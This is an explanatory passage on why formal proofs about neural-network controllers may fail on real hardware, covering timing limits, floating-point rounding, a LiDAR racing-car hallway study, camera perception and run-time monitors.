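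### Microseconds on a small chip

A microcontroller that runs at 100 megahertz and does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle has 2,000 cycles in a switching period of 20 microseconds. The ARCH-COMP cruise network needs 1,720 multiplications, so it would take at least 17.2 microseconds, leaving less than three microseconds to read the sensors, apply the activation functions and set the switch. Tatkare and colleagues' boost-converter network has about 42,500 parameters and would take more than 0.4 milliseconds, or about 21 switching periods.

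A network that only sets the duty cycle can run less often while a timer does the switching. If the network opens and closes the switch itself, it has to meet every deadline, so it must be very small unless it runs on an FPGA. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one task, and it can do many multiplications at once.

A shield takes much less computation to run. The compressed converter shield needs about ten comparisons per decision, which take half a microsecond if each uses five cycles.

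### Rounding

A graphics processor and a microcontroller may compute slightly different functions from the same network weights, because they may add the same products in different orders or use different numbers of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* illustrates the effect of order with 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1. A computer that works from left to right in double precision can return 0, because it cannot store the last digit of 2⁵³ + 1. If it subtracts before adding, it returns 1.

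Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these rounding differences can invalidate proofs. For a trained network, they efficiently found inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier returns wrong results. They chose these cases deliberately, so the results don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary controller.

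Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool that can replace each computed number with a small range guaranteed to contain the exact value. This mode runs only on CPUs, and users can switch it off to save time. With the mode on, the tool's result holds for the ideal network with exact arithmetic. The network on the device also rounds, and that error needs a separate bound.

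*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the robustness of networks that run in floating-point arithmetic. Earlier tools include QNNVerifier, which checks quantised networks (those whose numbers have only a few bits). For a control loop, an engineer can use the same method as when replacing a large network with a smaller one. The engineer bounds the largest difference between the verified and deployed networks' outputs, then enlarges the set of commands by that amount.

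The effect of rounding depends on the proof's margin. If a chip stores the duty cycle in 8 bits, it rounds it by at most 0.002. Schwan and colleagues' robust stability proof leaves a margin of 0.027 for errors outside the network, well above this rounding error. Storing the weights in 8 bits may change the output much more and would require a new search for the largest error. Mandal and colleagues' docking certificate, in contrast, has to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step. In single precision, rounding can change a number between 1 and 2 by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the combined error in two such values can exceed the required fall. A check with a margin this small is unreliable unless the verifier accounts for rounding.

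The sensor's analogue-to-digital converter also rounds each reading. A 10-bit converter that covers 0 to 20 volts has steps of about 0.02 volts. Mari, Melatti and colleagues (2011), in *Quantized Feedback Control Software Synthesis from System Level Formal Specifications*, included this quantisation from the start when they generated control software for buck converters from a formal model. Their controllers are not learned, but a verifier can treat rounding the same way for a neural network, as a small uncertainty in every reading.

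### A racing car in a hallway

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of a proof on a physical device. A small racing car drives through a hallway at up to 2.4 m/s and steers by LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along many laser rays. A network turns these distances into a steering angle. The safety property requires the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one right-angled turn.

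Ivanov and colleagues modelled the car's motion and calculated the length of each ray from the car's position and the surrounding walls. The full sensor has 1,081 rays, but they trained twelve networks on 21 rays each and verified ten of them with Verisig. For the other two, verification was still running after ten hours, even on very small pieces of the starting set. With 41 rays, Verisig verified one network on all but two of 100 pieces, and with 61 rays it verified none.

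They then drove every network ten times in the real hallway with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times in the hallway as it was. Adding up their results gives the following numbers of runs without a crash:

| Networks | Reflective surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two unverified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

A laser ray that hits a reflective surface may not return, and the sensor registers nothing there. The model does not include these faults. Of the rays that did return, more than 90 percent measured distances within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction. Some faults remained even in the covered hallway, and they caused the crashes there.

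In the covered hallway, the verified networks were mostly safe, but so were the two unverified ones, so the experiment doesn't show that verification made a difference. Ivanov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving there. In the unmodified hallway, one verified network crashed in all ten runs. The training algorithm predicted safe driving better than verification did. Verified networks trained with TD3 completed 50 of 60 runs, while those trained with the older DDPG algorithm completed 14 of 40.

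The faults can be modelled. When Ivanov and colleagues simulated the loss of five random rays near the turn, the networks that had crashed often in reality also crashed often in the simulation. But the researchers could not train a network that coped with the missing rays. A proof would also become much harder, because there are 20,349 ways to lose five of 21 rays at every decision. The verifier could instead let each ray return any value from the true distance to the sensor's maximum of five metres, but almost any steering command might then be possible, and the proof would probably fail.

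### Cameras

Engineers can't write down an equation like the LiDAR study's for a camera, because an image depends on light, road surface and many other details. In their emergency-braking study, Cai, Fan and Bak used a generative network in place of the camera, so a proof about that loop covers only the images the network can produce.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) replace the camera and the perception network with a simple rule to avoid analysing images. In their lane-keeping example, a large network uses each image to estimate the car's heading and its distance from the lane centre, and a conventional controller steers. The replacement rule returns a set of possible estimates around a centre. They find this centre by linear regression on recorded estimates, then use an optimisation program to make the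 set as large as possible without including any estimate that would lead to a safety violation. The loop with this replacement is safe by construction, which they confirmed with a tool that checks the controller's C code.

Hsieh and colleagues count how often the real network's estimates fall inside the set on test images from a simulator, but they don't try to prove that the estimates always do. The share is over 90 percent in some conditions and much lower in others. They warn against reading it as a probability of safety, because nobody knows how the test images relate to those on the road.

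Part of the mismatch comes from their requirement that the tracking error never grows, which is stricter than staying in the lane. Suppose the steering moves the car sideways by half of its estimated offset in each step. A car 1 metre from the centre gets no farther away as long as the estimate is wrong by less than 1 metre, but a car 10 centimetres from the centre may move farther away if the estimate is wrong by just over 10 centimetres. This counts as unsafe, even though it is harmless in a lane 4 metres wide. More of the network's estimates would satisfy a looser requirement, though that requirement could be harder to prove.

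### Checking the assumptions during operation

A run-time monitor can check whether the device still behaves like its model. The method in *Model-bounded monitoring of hybrid systems* (2021) starts from a recorded state and computes which states a bounding model allows before the next recording. If a new measurement lies outside this set, the device no longer meets the conditions of the proof, and a backup controller can take over. A tighter model detects deviations earlier but raises more false alarms, each of which switches control to the more cautious backup.

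A monitor may also detect a failed assumption too late. An envelope computed for a lead car at constant speed allows the follower to drive right behind it. If the lead car then brakes hard, the monitor can detect this within one control period, but the gap is already too short for the follower to stop. The monitor helps only if the controller already keeps enough distance to recover after the assumption fails, which rules out the closer following that the assumption allowed.

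Authorities ask for evidence about these gaps as well as about the network. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, developers should define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and verify the network again after converting it for the target hardware. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, calls for a safety argument for the AI component and for monitoring after release. Neither document requires a formal proof. A developer can include one in the evidence, but the developer of the LiDAR car would also have to account for the reflective surfaces.
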